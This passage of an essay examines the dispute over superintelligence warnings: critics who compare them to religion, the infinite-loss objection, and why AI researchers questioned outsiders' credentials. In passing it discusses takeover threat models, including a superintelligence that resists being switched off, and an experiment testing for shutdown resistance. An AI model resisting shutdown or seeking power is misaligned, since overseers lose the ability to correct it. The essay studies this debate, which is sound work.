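The claim about language is true, at least of Musk. Oren Etzioni complained to Carmichael that Musk used "literally religious imagery" to attack AI, referring to Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Etzioni respected Bostrom's work on the same danger, so his objection was to Musk's way of talking. Bostrom was also uneasy about tone, and told Carmichael that people who want the world to prepare should take care not to provoke "public backlashes, or alarmism, or crazies".

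Musk's argument to the governors, that regulators usually act too late and that no company will slow down alone, doesn't depend on his demon metaphor. The National Catholic Reporter found that people in Silicon Valley were using increasingly religious language about AI, both when they predicted the destruction of humanity and when they looked forward to merging with machines. People also use religious language about real dangers. Robert Oppenheimer said that the first atomic test made him think of a line from Hindu scripture.

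### A god that people build

Under the heading "Religion 2.0" in *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski argued that belief in AI risk has the structure of a religion. In his account, believers imagine a machine with the attributes of God, all-powerful and all-knowing, that offers eternal life. It will be kind if the programmers got the code right, and otherwise it will be the Devil. They say people must act at once because the fate of the world is at stake, and "of course, they need money!" He called this a clever trick because atheists who would never accept God at the outset can imagine building one.

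The hope of immortality is the closest parallel to religion. Cegłowski described a superintelligence that reads his memories of his father and creates a simulation of his father, which is very like resurrection. But a person can fear an unfriendly superintelligence without hoping that a friendly one will bring back the dead.

The comparison with God is looser. Bostrom's superintelligence is far better than people at practically everything, but it is far from omnipotent. MIRI noted in its reply to the talk that all the computing power in the universe would not be enough to crack a standard 2048-bit encryption key by trying every possibility. A machine with such limits could still be too powerful for people to resist.

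Urgency and appeals for money are weak parallels, because they fit almost any campaign, including one to buy a hospital a new scanner.

Cegłowski also said that these arguments are hard to give up once accepted, because they appeal to religious instincts. This would be evidence of irrationality if he had shown it, but he gave no examples of people who kept the belief after their reasons for it had failed. In MIRI's reply, Graves said what would change his mind. That is some evidence against Cegłowski's claim, though it is easier to name such conditions than to change one's mind when they are met.

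Jaron Lanier, a practitioner who had been chief scientist of a company Google bought for its work on face recognition, had made a similar criticism two years earlier. In *The Myth Of AI* he described technically minded people who reject traditional religion, look for something more scientific and end up recreating the old superstitions. He said they expect an "end of days", after which a supremely powerful entity will run the world and people should be in "terrified awe" of it. He included both people who welcome this future and people who dread it, and named Hawking and Musk among the second group, though he said he respected both tremendously.

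Lanier was mainly worried about who profits from the belief. He argued that priests have often told people to serve a god when the work served the priests, and that the builders of the pyramids were in practice working for an elite. He thought something similar was happening to translators. Because people credit the machine for the translators' work, the translators get nothing and the money goes to whoever owns the computers. This is a serious argument about pay, and it is equally strong whether or not superintelligence is coming.

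Lanier also argued that people were afraid of the wrong thing. If somebody invented a cheap 3-D-printed drone that could kill, he said, it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or a program sent the drones out, so society would have to control the drones and could forget about the program. That is sensible advice about a weapon that anyone could direct, but it is less convincing as an answer to Bostrom, whose argument is about a program that finds its own means of doing harm and resists attempts to stop it.

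### What scholars of religion found

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, was comparing ideas about AI with religion before the warnings of 2014. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: a feeling of alienation in this world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robotics and AI.

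The most important of these books were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both lament that the body learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect machines to become vastly more intelligent than people, and people to escape death by "uploading" their minds into computers. Some of these minds would bring back the dead as detailed simulations. Moravec and Kurzweil consider all this inevitable, much as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra present the course of history as already settled by God.

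Geraci worked mostly from texts, but for a book that he also called *Apocalyptic AI* he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) also describes his visit to Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He also surveyed robotics hobbyists and found that 30% had read at least one book of this kind. But those readers may not have believed the books, and the hobbyists chose whether to answer. He therefore has good evidence about what the books contain but much weaker evidence about what people who build robots believe.

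Geraci did not think the predictions' likeness to religion refuted them. He wanted people to notice the theology because it influences public debate and research funding, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", and he observed that many experts found the predictions plausible. He also counted transhumanism as a religion, but under a very broad definition. It covers any effort to work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, so one would expect a movement to improve the human species to meet it.

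His subjects also differed from the people in the later dispute, because Moravec and Kurzweil promised paradise. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, described the belief in four parts: the universe divides into mind and body, or software and hardware; people suffer because biological minds are slow and mortal; a glorious world of computation will overcome these limits; and people will enter that world by uploading their minds.

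Russell's warning about a machine that drains a river to improve a farm's yield has none of the four. Bostrom is a harder case because he co-founded a transhumanist association and has written about the future in rapturous terms. Cegłowski quoted a passage in which Bostrom represents the happiness of each possible future life as a tear of joy and calculates that the tears could refill the oceans every second for an almost unimaginably long time. The passage resembles the books Geraci studied, but Bostrom's argument about goals doesn't depend on it.

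Some scholars use wider definitions. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, includes both the belief that technology will destroy humanity and the belief that it will bring a golden age. Millenarianism originally meant the expectation that Christ would reign on Earth for a thousand years, but Crockford says she uses the word in a "looser sense", for events that bring sudden change. The AI warnings therefore have the structure of an end-times belief under her definition, though mostly not under Geraci's.

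The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both people who fear AI and people who welcome it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2017) examines a post that caused uproar in 2010 on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. The user Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who knew it was possible but did not help create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. The idea frightened some readers, and Yudkowsky banned discussion of it.

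Singler compared Roko's post to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. She considered the expectation of a machine that punishes unbelievers an example of "implicit religion". The comparison is apt, but the post is not typical of the warnings, since neither Bostrom nor Russell relied on such a machine.

Singler also did fieldwork at a two-day transhumanist conference of about 60 people in Britain, where she joined in the discussions, and on LessWrong, where she mostly read without posting. Geraci and Robinson summarise her as concluding that anxiety is at the root of both the hopes and the fears. At the conference she remarked that the members' search for an ultimate basis of goodness sounded rather like religious talk about God, which they strongly denied. Singler thought they might be drawing on religious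 ideas unconsciously. That is possible, but it is hard to see how they could have disproved it.

She did not treat the likeness as a refutation either. She was more interested in what predictions about AI show about people's lives now than in whether they will come true.

### The same checklist for other beliefs

A checklist for spotting religious belief isn't much use if it also picks out well-founded warnings. Nuclear war and climate change make good tests, because both are real dangers that people often describe in apocalyptic terms.

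Long before the dispute about AI, the historian Norman Cohn wrote that millenarian sects expect a salvation that is collective, happens on Earth, comes soon and suddenly, transforms life totally and involves supernatural help. An encyclopedia article, *New Religious Movements*, quotes his list. The table applies Cohn's five marks and then Cegłowski's four parallels. For the warnings, it applies Cohn's marks to the predicted disaster instead of to salvation.

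| | Superintelligence warnings | Nuclear war warnings | Climate warnings | Kurzweil's promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | At first, then across space |
| Soon and sudden | Possibly | Possibly | Already under way, mostly gradual | Yes |
| Total | Yes | In the worst case | In the worst case | Yes |
| Supernatural help | No | No | No | No |
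| Godlike being | Arguably | No | No | Arguably |
| Immortality | Not in the warning itself | No | No | Yes |
| Urgency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less, since he thinks it inevitable |
| Appeals for money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kurzweil's promises about AI resemble religion most closely, so if resembling a religion discredits a belief, it should discredit optimism about AI at least as much as fear of it. The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS quotes, calls the movement around Kurzweil's ideas "a kind of secular religion". The founder of Way of the Future, a church of AI mentioned in The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, wanted people to worship AI rather than fear it.

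Warnings about nuclear war share most of the features that make warnings about superintelligence look religious. Lockhart (2022), an editor of a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, finds the same way of thinking in ideas about nuclear weapons and asteroid impacts. CDAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* describes a broader definition of millennialism, by Catherine Wessinger, that includes secular groups, such as those who expect help from UFOs. Her definition would cover the robed visitors in Cegłowski's story and might cover some environmentalists.

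Unlike the other two, the AI warnings involve a godlike being. But the two sides disagree about whether people could build such a machine. A critic who calls the warnings religious because of the machine's powers, and then treats that as a reason to think the machine impossible, is arguing in a circle.

People believe that nuclear weapons and climate change are dangerous because atomic bombs have destroyed two cities and thermometers have recorded the warming. In 2017 there was no comparable evidence about superintelligence. That was a good reason to be less sure of the AI warnings, whether or not anyone used religious language about a demon or eternal life.

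### Does the likeness reveal a mistake?

On April Fools' Day 2017, Scott Alexander replied to Cegłowski on Slate Star Codex with *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk*, a parody of the Catholic writer. His Chesterton agrees that thinking machines resemble genies and fallen angels, but says the resemblance doesn't matter. He points out that Magellan outdid the voyages of Sinbad, and that aeroplanes fly higher than any magic carpet. He says it was reasonable to doubt the Wright brothers because Leonardo da Vinci had failed to fly, but "madness to say they will never fly because Daedalus could".

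That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that something is impossible because it resembles a myth. The parody's joke that fairy tales inevitably come true goes too far, because it relies on well-chosen examples, and nobody has found the fountain of youth. Alexander admitted in the comments that the real Chesterton would probably have been "totally against all of this".

The parody also answers Cegłowski's complaint that belief in superintelligence makes malaria and poverty seem unimportant. Alexander's Chesterton has heard atheists say much the same of the Church, and he replies that churches run kitchens for the poor. He credits Bill Gates, who shared the worry about AI, with giving two billion pounds to fight malaria. He also mentions a doctor, plainly Alexander himself, who gave 7,500 pounds to a malaria charity and treated patients in Haiti during a cholera epidemic. Alexander hinted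 in the parody that Cegłowski had given nothing, but the next day he added a note that Cegłowski does give to charity. The examples show that people can fear AI and still support other good causes, but not how often that fear crowds those causes out.

MIRI replied more plainly that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and people can tell them apart by looking at the arguments and the results. This is right, but until somebody builds superintelligence, people can judge claims about it only by the arguments.

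John Tyndall drew much the same contrast between science and religion when he argued with clergymen. Cegłowski's complaint that nobody can test claims about superintelligence is ordinary criticism. Calling such claims a religion is also boundary work when practitioners do it to tell the public that the claims fall outside their science. Lanier came close to this when he said that AI had added "a layer of religious thinking" to what should be a technical field.

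The prayer experiment that Tyndall encouraged would have treated a religious claim as a factual one that observation could support or undermine. Researchers can test parts of the AI warnings in the same way, for example by giving a capable system a harmless goal and seeing whether it tries to stop people from switching it off. The result would be informative whatever the researchers believed, though it would not settle how a far more intelligent system would behave.

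The philosopher Don Howard had a better reason than mere resemblance for calling the fear irrational. Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, his reply to Musk's speech to the governors, objects to treating extinction as an infinite loss. The expected loss is the probability *p* multiplied by the size of the loss, and for any *p* above zero,

*p* × ∞ = ∞

If a catastrophe is treated as infinitely bad, a one in a trillion chance of it counts as much as a 50% chance, and no benefit can outweigh it. Howard pointed out that every innovation carries some tiny risk of catastrophe, so people who reasoned this way could never invent anything. Pascal's wager has the same flaw, so of the comparisons with religion, this one is most closely tied to an error in reasoning.

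But a warning about AI doesn't have to assume an infinite loss, and when the loss is finite, its probability matters. A 5% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive means an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of 8,000. Researchers surveyed by Grace's team gave a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, assuming that high-level machine intelligence arrives. Howard's objection works against people who rely on trillions of future lives and a minute probability, as Cegłowski accused believers of doing, but not against people who think the danger is fairly likely.

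Howard also argued that companies had no reason to build general-purpose AI because the demand was for systems that did particular tasks. That argument now looks wrong, since more than a billion people use general-purpose AI.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

Critics still use the comparison, usually alongside other arguments. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) calls the idea of a technological singularity an "eschatological vision" that fuses religion with a love of technology. Grba's broader criticism of existential risk research rests mostly on other grounds. For example, Grba argues that writers such as Russell and Tegmark treat human interests as universal, when people disagree deeply about what they want. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to give a machine human values, but it does not make a machine with the wrong values less dangerous.

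Grba is less fair to Bostrom. Grba says Bostrom assumes that intelligent beings tend to dominate others because evolution made humans and other animals that way. Bostrom actually argues that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, which doesn't depend on how humans evolved. Grba also says that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, but Bostrom's book has a chapter on the possible paths to it.

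In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) draws on Geraci's work and extends the comparison to "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Thelot describes the superintelligence they fear as "quasi-magical" and sets their scenario beside a list of dates people have predicted for the apocalypse.

A long record of failed predictions is a fair reason for caution, especially towards anyone who names a year. It gives less reason to doubt people like Hawking, who said that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to read about it. Warnings of disasters that left survivors, such as floods, epidemics and wars, would be a better comparison, since some of those warnings came true.

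## Why researchers drew the line

Many researchers who thought the warnings were mistaken said so without calling them a religion or asking who worked in AI. Others brought up credentials, which could have several explanations.

Gieryn's three goals suggest some possible reasons. AI researchers may have wanted to be the public's authority on AI's future, to keep rivals from taking attention and money, or to protect their field from regulation and another loss of funding. A simpler explanation is that they knew how poorly their systems worked and sincerely thought the danger was remote. The same researcher could have had more than one of these reasons.

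### Signs of self-interest

The best evidence that researchers wanted authority comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed the AAAI when Musk addressed the governors. In Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, he calls for an open discussion of AI's effects on society but describes Musk's takeover scenarios as far-fetched. In Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate. The head of a professional body has reason to care who speaks for the field, but anyone who thought Musk was wrong would also have objected to his large audience.

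Galanos noticed an "impressive lack of voices" from practitioners in the public discussion of AI. If researchers had badly wanted to control that discussion, more of them would probably have joined it.

Rivalry for money is hard to see in these years. Musk's fund for safety research was worth $10 million, while companies such as Google and Baidu spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016 alone, according to a McKinsey estimate that Galanos quotes. Rivalry for attention is more plausible, since Etzioni and Calo both complained that talk of doom distracted people from harms AI was already causing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote on Facebook that she wasn't worried about machines taking over the world, but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community". She was competing with the warnings for attention, but by criticizing her profession rather than defending it.

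AI researchers also had rivals within their own field. In the later talk, Galanos describes researchers in symbolic AI as wary of another AI winter and often critical of the idea that AI threatens humanity. They also dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. Neural-network researchers had long avoided the name "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic expectations, and returned to it once their methods succeeded. One of Galanos's interviewees, who could choose the title of her master's degree in 2000, avoided "artificial intelligence" because it sounded so old-fashioned.

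Rivalry between symbolic and neural-network researchers may explain some of the dismissals. Neural networks had produced most of the successes that inspired talk of superintelligence, so a symbolic researcher who attacked such talk may also have been attacking a competing approach. But rivalry doesn't explain the best-known dismissals, which came from Ng and LeCun, who both worked on neural networks. So did Hinton and Bengio, who later became alarmed.

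Galanos is not neutral in the dispute either. The 2019 paper on expanding experts calls these experts' knowledge of AI "questionable". *AI hype and experts* (Galanos, 2019), the summary of a talk given that year, describes Bostrom's book as based on "suspicious data in terms of expertise". The interviews are more useful than these judgements because they record what practitioners said.

Several researchers worried about another AI winter. Britain's Science Research Council had cut its support for AI after a critical 1973 report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. An interviewee whom Galanos calls Theodore Prover recalled that a government programme in the 1980s paid for AI research under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", because AI still had a bad reputation. Researchers hated the name, he said, "but we still took the money". Another interviewee, Edmond Intelligendson,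 thought that people who were almost betting on AI to solve their problems would be disappointed, which could bring on a new winter.

A researcher who expects inflated hopes to end in a backlash has a reason to play down superintelligence, but those hopes also brought in money. Maurice Constructeur, who applies machine learning to the construction industry, said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it didn't promise AI. Dalia Virtualia, a roboticist, told Galanos about a colleague who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. She and others had warned him that speech recognition did not yet work on children's voices, but the reviewers, who were social scientists, would not approve his proposal unless he promised speech recognition. Researchers who depended on such reviewers had reason both to resent outsiders' expectations and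 to go along with them.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) provides the closest thing to private evidence of self-interest. It reports that after a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted that paper's authors because they were concerned about its effect on the development and funding of AI research. Gieryn's own cases mostly lack this kind of evidence. But Yampolskiy neither names nor quotes the researchers, and they could have worried about funding without denying the danger the paper described.

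### What researchers knew about their systems

There is also good evidence that researchers sincerely doubted the warnings. Etzioni set up a $50,000 challenge to build an AI that could pass part of an eighth-grade science test. Carmichael reports that all of the more than 8,000 participants failed. That result alone could have persuaded a researcher that superintelligence was a long way off.

Galanos's interviewees spoke under pseudonyms, so they had less reason than Ng or Brooks to say what would look good in public. Virtualia said she would like to build a robot that could help around the house, but that this was "not on the horizon" and was ambitious enough without "visions of robots taking over the world". Isaac Cognispatious, a retired researcher, remembered that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had once thought the problems of vision might be solved in a summer. When researchers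 tried to build machines that could see, they discovered how shallow their understanding was. All the interviewees had experience of British AI, so their accounts don't show what the American critics were thinking, but Brooks and Ng made similar points about robots and translation.

Researchers' doubts also predated the dispute. Eric Horvitz convened the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009, as Yampolskiy notes, five years before Hawking's article and eight before Musk's speech to the governors. Its members could not have been reacting to either, but they did remember the AI winters.

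This explains why researchers disagreed with Hawking better than it explains why some of them mentioned his job. Brooks may have used "don't work in AI themselves" as shorthand for years of watching robots fail, an experience he couldn't easily convey in an interview. That reading is charitable, but it fits his next remark about how hard it is to make a working product.

### Russell on defensiveness

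Stuart Russell thought many of his colleagues were simply being defensive. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he describes "various forms of denial" among well-known AI researchers. One argument he had come across was that nobody needs to worry about superhuman AI, because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

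A report from AI100, a long-term Stanford study of AI, surprised him most. It said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never publicly claimed this. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Since the report gave no argument for the claim, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to "circle the wagons" against what looked like attacks on AI.

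Russell presents this as a suspicion, and he has no evidence of the motives behind the report. It may only have been meant to reassure readers alarmed by films. But he also wrote that it is odd to defend AI by saying that it will never succeed, and this counts against a more calculating motive. Funders pay for AI because they hope it will succeed, so a researcher thinking mainly about grants would have had a better argument available. Wounded pride or sincere disbelief explains the remark better.

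Russell also had a stake in the debate. He founded and directs a research centre at Berkeley that studies the problem he accused others of denying, and the article appeared the same month as his book.

If Bostrom was right about tribalism, he was right to worry that alarm could alienate the researchers who would have to do the safety work. When Carmichael asked about Musk's warnings, Etzioni replied, "You're putting a red cloth in front of a bull." Bostrom also told Carmichael that it would not do for researchers "to just pretend that there is no possible thing that could go wrong".

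The alarm does not seem to have turned the whole field against safety research. Etzioni signed the open letter of January 2015 alongside Musk, and only 11% of the researchers Grace's team asked in 2016 said the problem Russell described was not real. Some researchers may still have avoided the subject because they did not want to be associated with the people raising the alarm.

### Baum and Yampolskiy on the sceptics

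Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. In *October Newsletter*, he announced two papers on superintelligence, one about scepticism as a political tool. He distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims. He models the second kind on the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s tried to avoid regulation by persuading people that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven.

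In 2018 Baum found only hints of this in AI. Some academics seemed to be playing down hype to protect their field's reputation, and some company leaders had a motive to avoid regulation. But he saw no advertising campaigns and few attacks on scholars. The worst he found was the comparison of Bostrom with Donald Trump, for which Etzioni apologised. Baum also thought AI researchers had little reason to fear for their jobs during a boom that rested on real achievements, though those who remembered earlier busts might be more nervous.

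He added that companies could instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their love of nature. This is a fair point, but it makes self-interest hard to test. If a company may be trying to avoid regulation whether it sounds calm or alarmed, its tone is weak evidence of its motives.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is far less restrained. He compares AI researchers who deny the danger to tobacco and oil companies, and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to grasp a thing if their pay depends on not grasping it. He sorts sceptics into six groups:

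- "non-experts"
- "wrong experts", who know AI but not AI safety
- professional sceptics, who question everything
- people who have not read the literature
- people who have met only weak versions of the arguments
- people with a conflict of interest or a bias

In describing the "wrong experts", Yampolskiy reasonably points out that someone who knows everything about cement does not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. Much the same argument can be made against treating every AI practitioner as an authority on superintelligence. But his first two groups together leave hardly anyone qualified to disagree with him except other safety researchers, most of whom chose the subject because they were worried. He also accuses sceptics of contradicting a scientific consensus, by which he largely means the consensus of the AI safety community.

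Yampolskiy's complaint about non-experts is the same kind of boundary work that Hawking and Musk had faced. He objects that people listen to "professional atheists", "web-developers" (a reference to Cegłowski) and "psychologists" on AI safety, when nobody would consult a lawyer about cancer. His own career depends on people taking AI risk seriously, so Sinclair's remark could apply to him as well. He concedes that evidence about future superintelligence is weaker than evidence about existing systems, and that doubt about superintelligence is therefore scepticism rather than denial.

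### What each explanation predicts

All these writers infer motives from what people said in public. A better approach is to ask how researchers would have behaved if a given motive had been their main one.

| If researchers mainly wanted to… | Outsiders who dismissed the risk | Musk's call for regulation | AI researchers who were worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| be the public's authority on AI | Criticise them too | Little change | Accept their right to speak |
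| keep attention and money from rivals | Ignore them unless they compete | Little change | Treat them as rivals |
| avoid regulation | Welcome them | Criticise Musk much more | Criticise them too |
| avoid another AI winter | Welcome them if they calm expectations | Little change | Criticise them if they raise expectations |
| correct what they thought was a mistake | Leave them alone, or correct bad arguments | Criticise Musk more, because the mistake now matters | Answer their arguments |

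### Did researchers object to Pinker and Kelly?

Many of the people who dismissed the danger did not work in AI either. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of robot takeovers "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Cegłowski, who also dismissed the danger, was a web developer. Researchers who believed that only practitioners can judge AI risk should have made the same objection to these men.

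People who were worried about AI objected. Russell replied to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that this would do little to help chimpanzees. Pinker had argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with any serious risk from AI, and Russell answered that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. Russell did not dismiss either man because of his profession, and he called Kelly "remarkably perceptive".

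Others were less polite. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) accused Michael Shermer, founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, of not seriously engaging with the literature. Torres, who had written for the Future of Life Institute, also quoted a safety researcher who begged someone to tell Pinker to read "anything on the issue that isn't a news story".

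In February 2018 Pinker said on a podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter that humanity was in deep trouble if "even Pinker" could not tell a car's narrow AI from general AI. It was a journalist, Morris (2018), who brought up credentials, reminding readers in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* that Pinker "is not a technologist, but a psychologist and linguist".

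There is no well-known case of Brooks, Ng, Etzioni, Domingos or Giannandrea saying anything similar about Pinker, Kelly or Cegłowski. According to Russell, LeCun often argued, much as Pinker did, that machines will not want to dominate people unless someone builds that desire into them.

Zuckerberg is another possible test, since he was not an AI researcher and dismissed the danger on video on 23 July 2017. Big Think described AI experts as joining in on Twitter to denounce Musk's fear-mongering, and quoted Domingos and the Google researcher François Chollet. But they had posted those tweets on 16 and 17 July in response to Musk's speech to the governors, about a week before Zuckerberg spoke, so the tweets don't show whether Domingos or Chollet thought Zuckerberg was qualified.

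The researchers' silence about Pinker's credentials suggests that they had no general objection to outsiders judging AI. They questioned the credentials of people they disagreed with but not those of allies. This doesn't show whether they were motivated by self-interest or honest disagreement. A researcher who feared regulation would have welcomed Pinker's help, and one who sincerely thought the danger remote would have found nothing to correct in his conclusion.

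Supporters of the warnings were just as selective about expertise. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* welcomed *Human Compatible* partly because Russell was "a more domain-relevant expert" than Bostrom. Yampolskiy criticised Cegłowski for being a web developer but not Musk for being a businessman.

The evidence is also limited, because researchers mostly spoke when reporters asked them to. Musk made news, so reporters called Brooks about Musk, and few had any reason to call him about Kelly. An experiment would be more informative. AI researchers could read a warning or a dismissal of about the same quality, with half of them told that a psychologist wrote it and half that a computer scientist did. Researchers would be using credentials selectively if the writer's stated profession mattered only for warnings, and applying a rule if it mattered equally for both.

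Researchers had earlier objected to another outsider, Lighthill, who was pessimistic about AI's prospects rather than afraid of its success. Cognispatious told Galanos that Lighthill hadn't understood enough about what was going on in AI. At least some researchers, then, would question a sceptical outsider's competence when his scepticism threatened their work, which suggests that the threat mattered more than whether the outsider expected too much of AI or too little. But Cognispatious also blamed the rival factions within AI, whose criticisms of one another Lighthill had cleverly used.

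### Regulation and worried researchers

Researchers criticised Musk more after he called for regulation. Hagemann (2017), in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, thought the speech to the governors was the first time Musk had asked for strict rules in advance, though he had favoured some oversight in 2014. Within days of the speech, Brooks, Pratt, Brady, Domingos, Chollet and Kambhampati had publicly disagreed with him. Axios reported the roboticists' comments as a rejection of regulation, and Brooks and Etzioni did argue against it.

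But not everyone who criticised Musk's speech was defending the field from regulation. Walsh called Musk alarmist but wanted governments to start regulating immediately. Chollet addressed the danger itself, tweeting that AI made a few existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created new ones. Ng, the JASON panel and Etzioni had dismissed the warnings before the speech. The speech was also major news, so reporters would have collected more reactions whatever Musk had proposed. Separating the effect of his proposal from that of the publicity would require counting critical comments per news story before and after the speech, and checking how many mentioned regulation.

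Russell is the best test of how researchers treated worried colleagues. Brooks left him out when listing people who did not work in AI, and Etzioni did not question his right to an opinion when answering Russell and Dafoe. Researchers who disagreed with Russell mostly had to answer his arguments. This is consistent with wanting to correct a mistake, but also with wanting to reserve authority for practitioners, since Russell was one.

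Scott Alexander gives a less flattering account on Slate Star Codex. He recalls that in about 2007 people told him to come back when anyone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, the answer was that real experts in the field didn't believe it. If the same people kept raising the standard, a lack of credentials was probably never their real objection. But Alexander was remembering conversations from his own side of the argument, and different people may have given the two answers.

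By 2023 Hinton and Bengio backed the warnings, but some critics were no more respectful. That June an editorial in the journal *Nature* complained of "fearmongering narratives". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people with interests at stake often attack the messenger. They recalled the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

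The *Challenger* engineers were practitioners who had worked on the system they were worried about, and their warnings were still dismissed. Price and Connelly admit that the link is looser in AI, because nobody had yet built the machine in question. Both had led the Cambridge centre that Hawking advised, so they had an interest in how people treated its warnings. *Nature*'s editors are not AI researchers, so their editorial is weak evidence of why Brooks or Ng spoke as they did years earlier.

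### The line between safety and ethics

AI safety had become its own field by the mid-2020s, and sociologists and others have since studied the people who work in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, based on the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues found close networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These help a small group to influence policy, but they may also lead its members to think too much alike, and such a community can come to regard its critics as uninformed without ever encountering a good critic.

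The most visible line is now between AI safety and AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of co-author collaborations stay within one of the two groups. If people chose co-authors at random, that figure would be 50% for groups of equal size, but 82% if one group had 90% of the people (0.9² + 0.1²). But the study also found that researchers in the two groups were further apart in the wider network of co-authors, which suggests that more than chance separates them.

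Specialists tend to work with other specialists, so co-authorship can't show whether one group is keeping another out. Interviews come closer to showing this. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one expert says that "the safety groups have money and presence" at a conference meant to bring the two sides together. Another complains that AI safety researchers do not yet accept studies of people as a necessary part of testing AI systems. These are a few people's impressions, but they fit Gieryn's idea of a contest over resources and whose methods count.

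Rivalry for money explains the 2026 dispute between safety and ethics better than it explains Ng's 2015 comparison of killer robots to overpopulation on Mars, because safety researchers had very little money in 2015.
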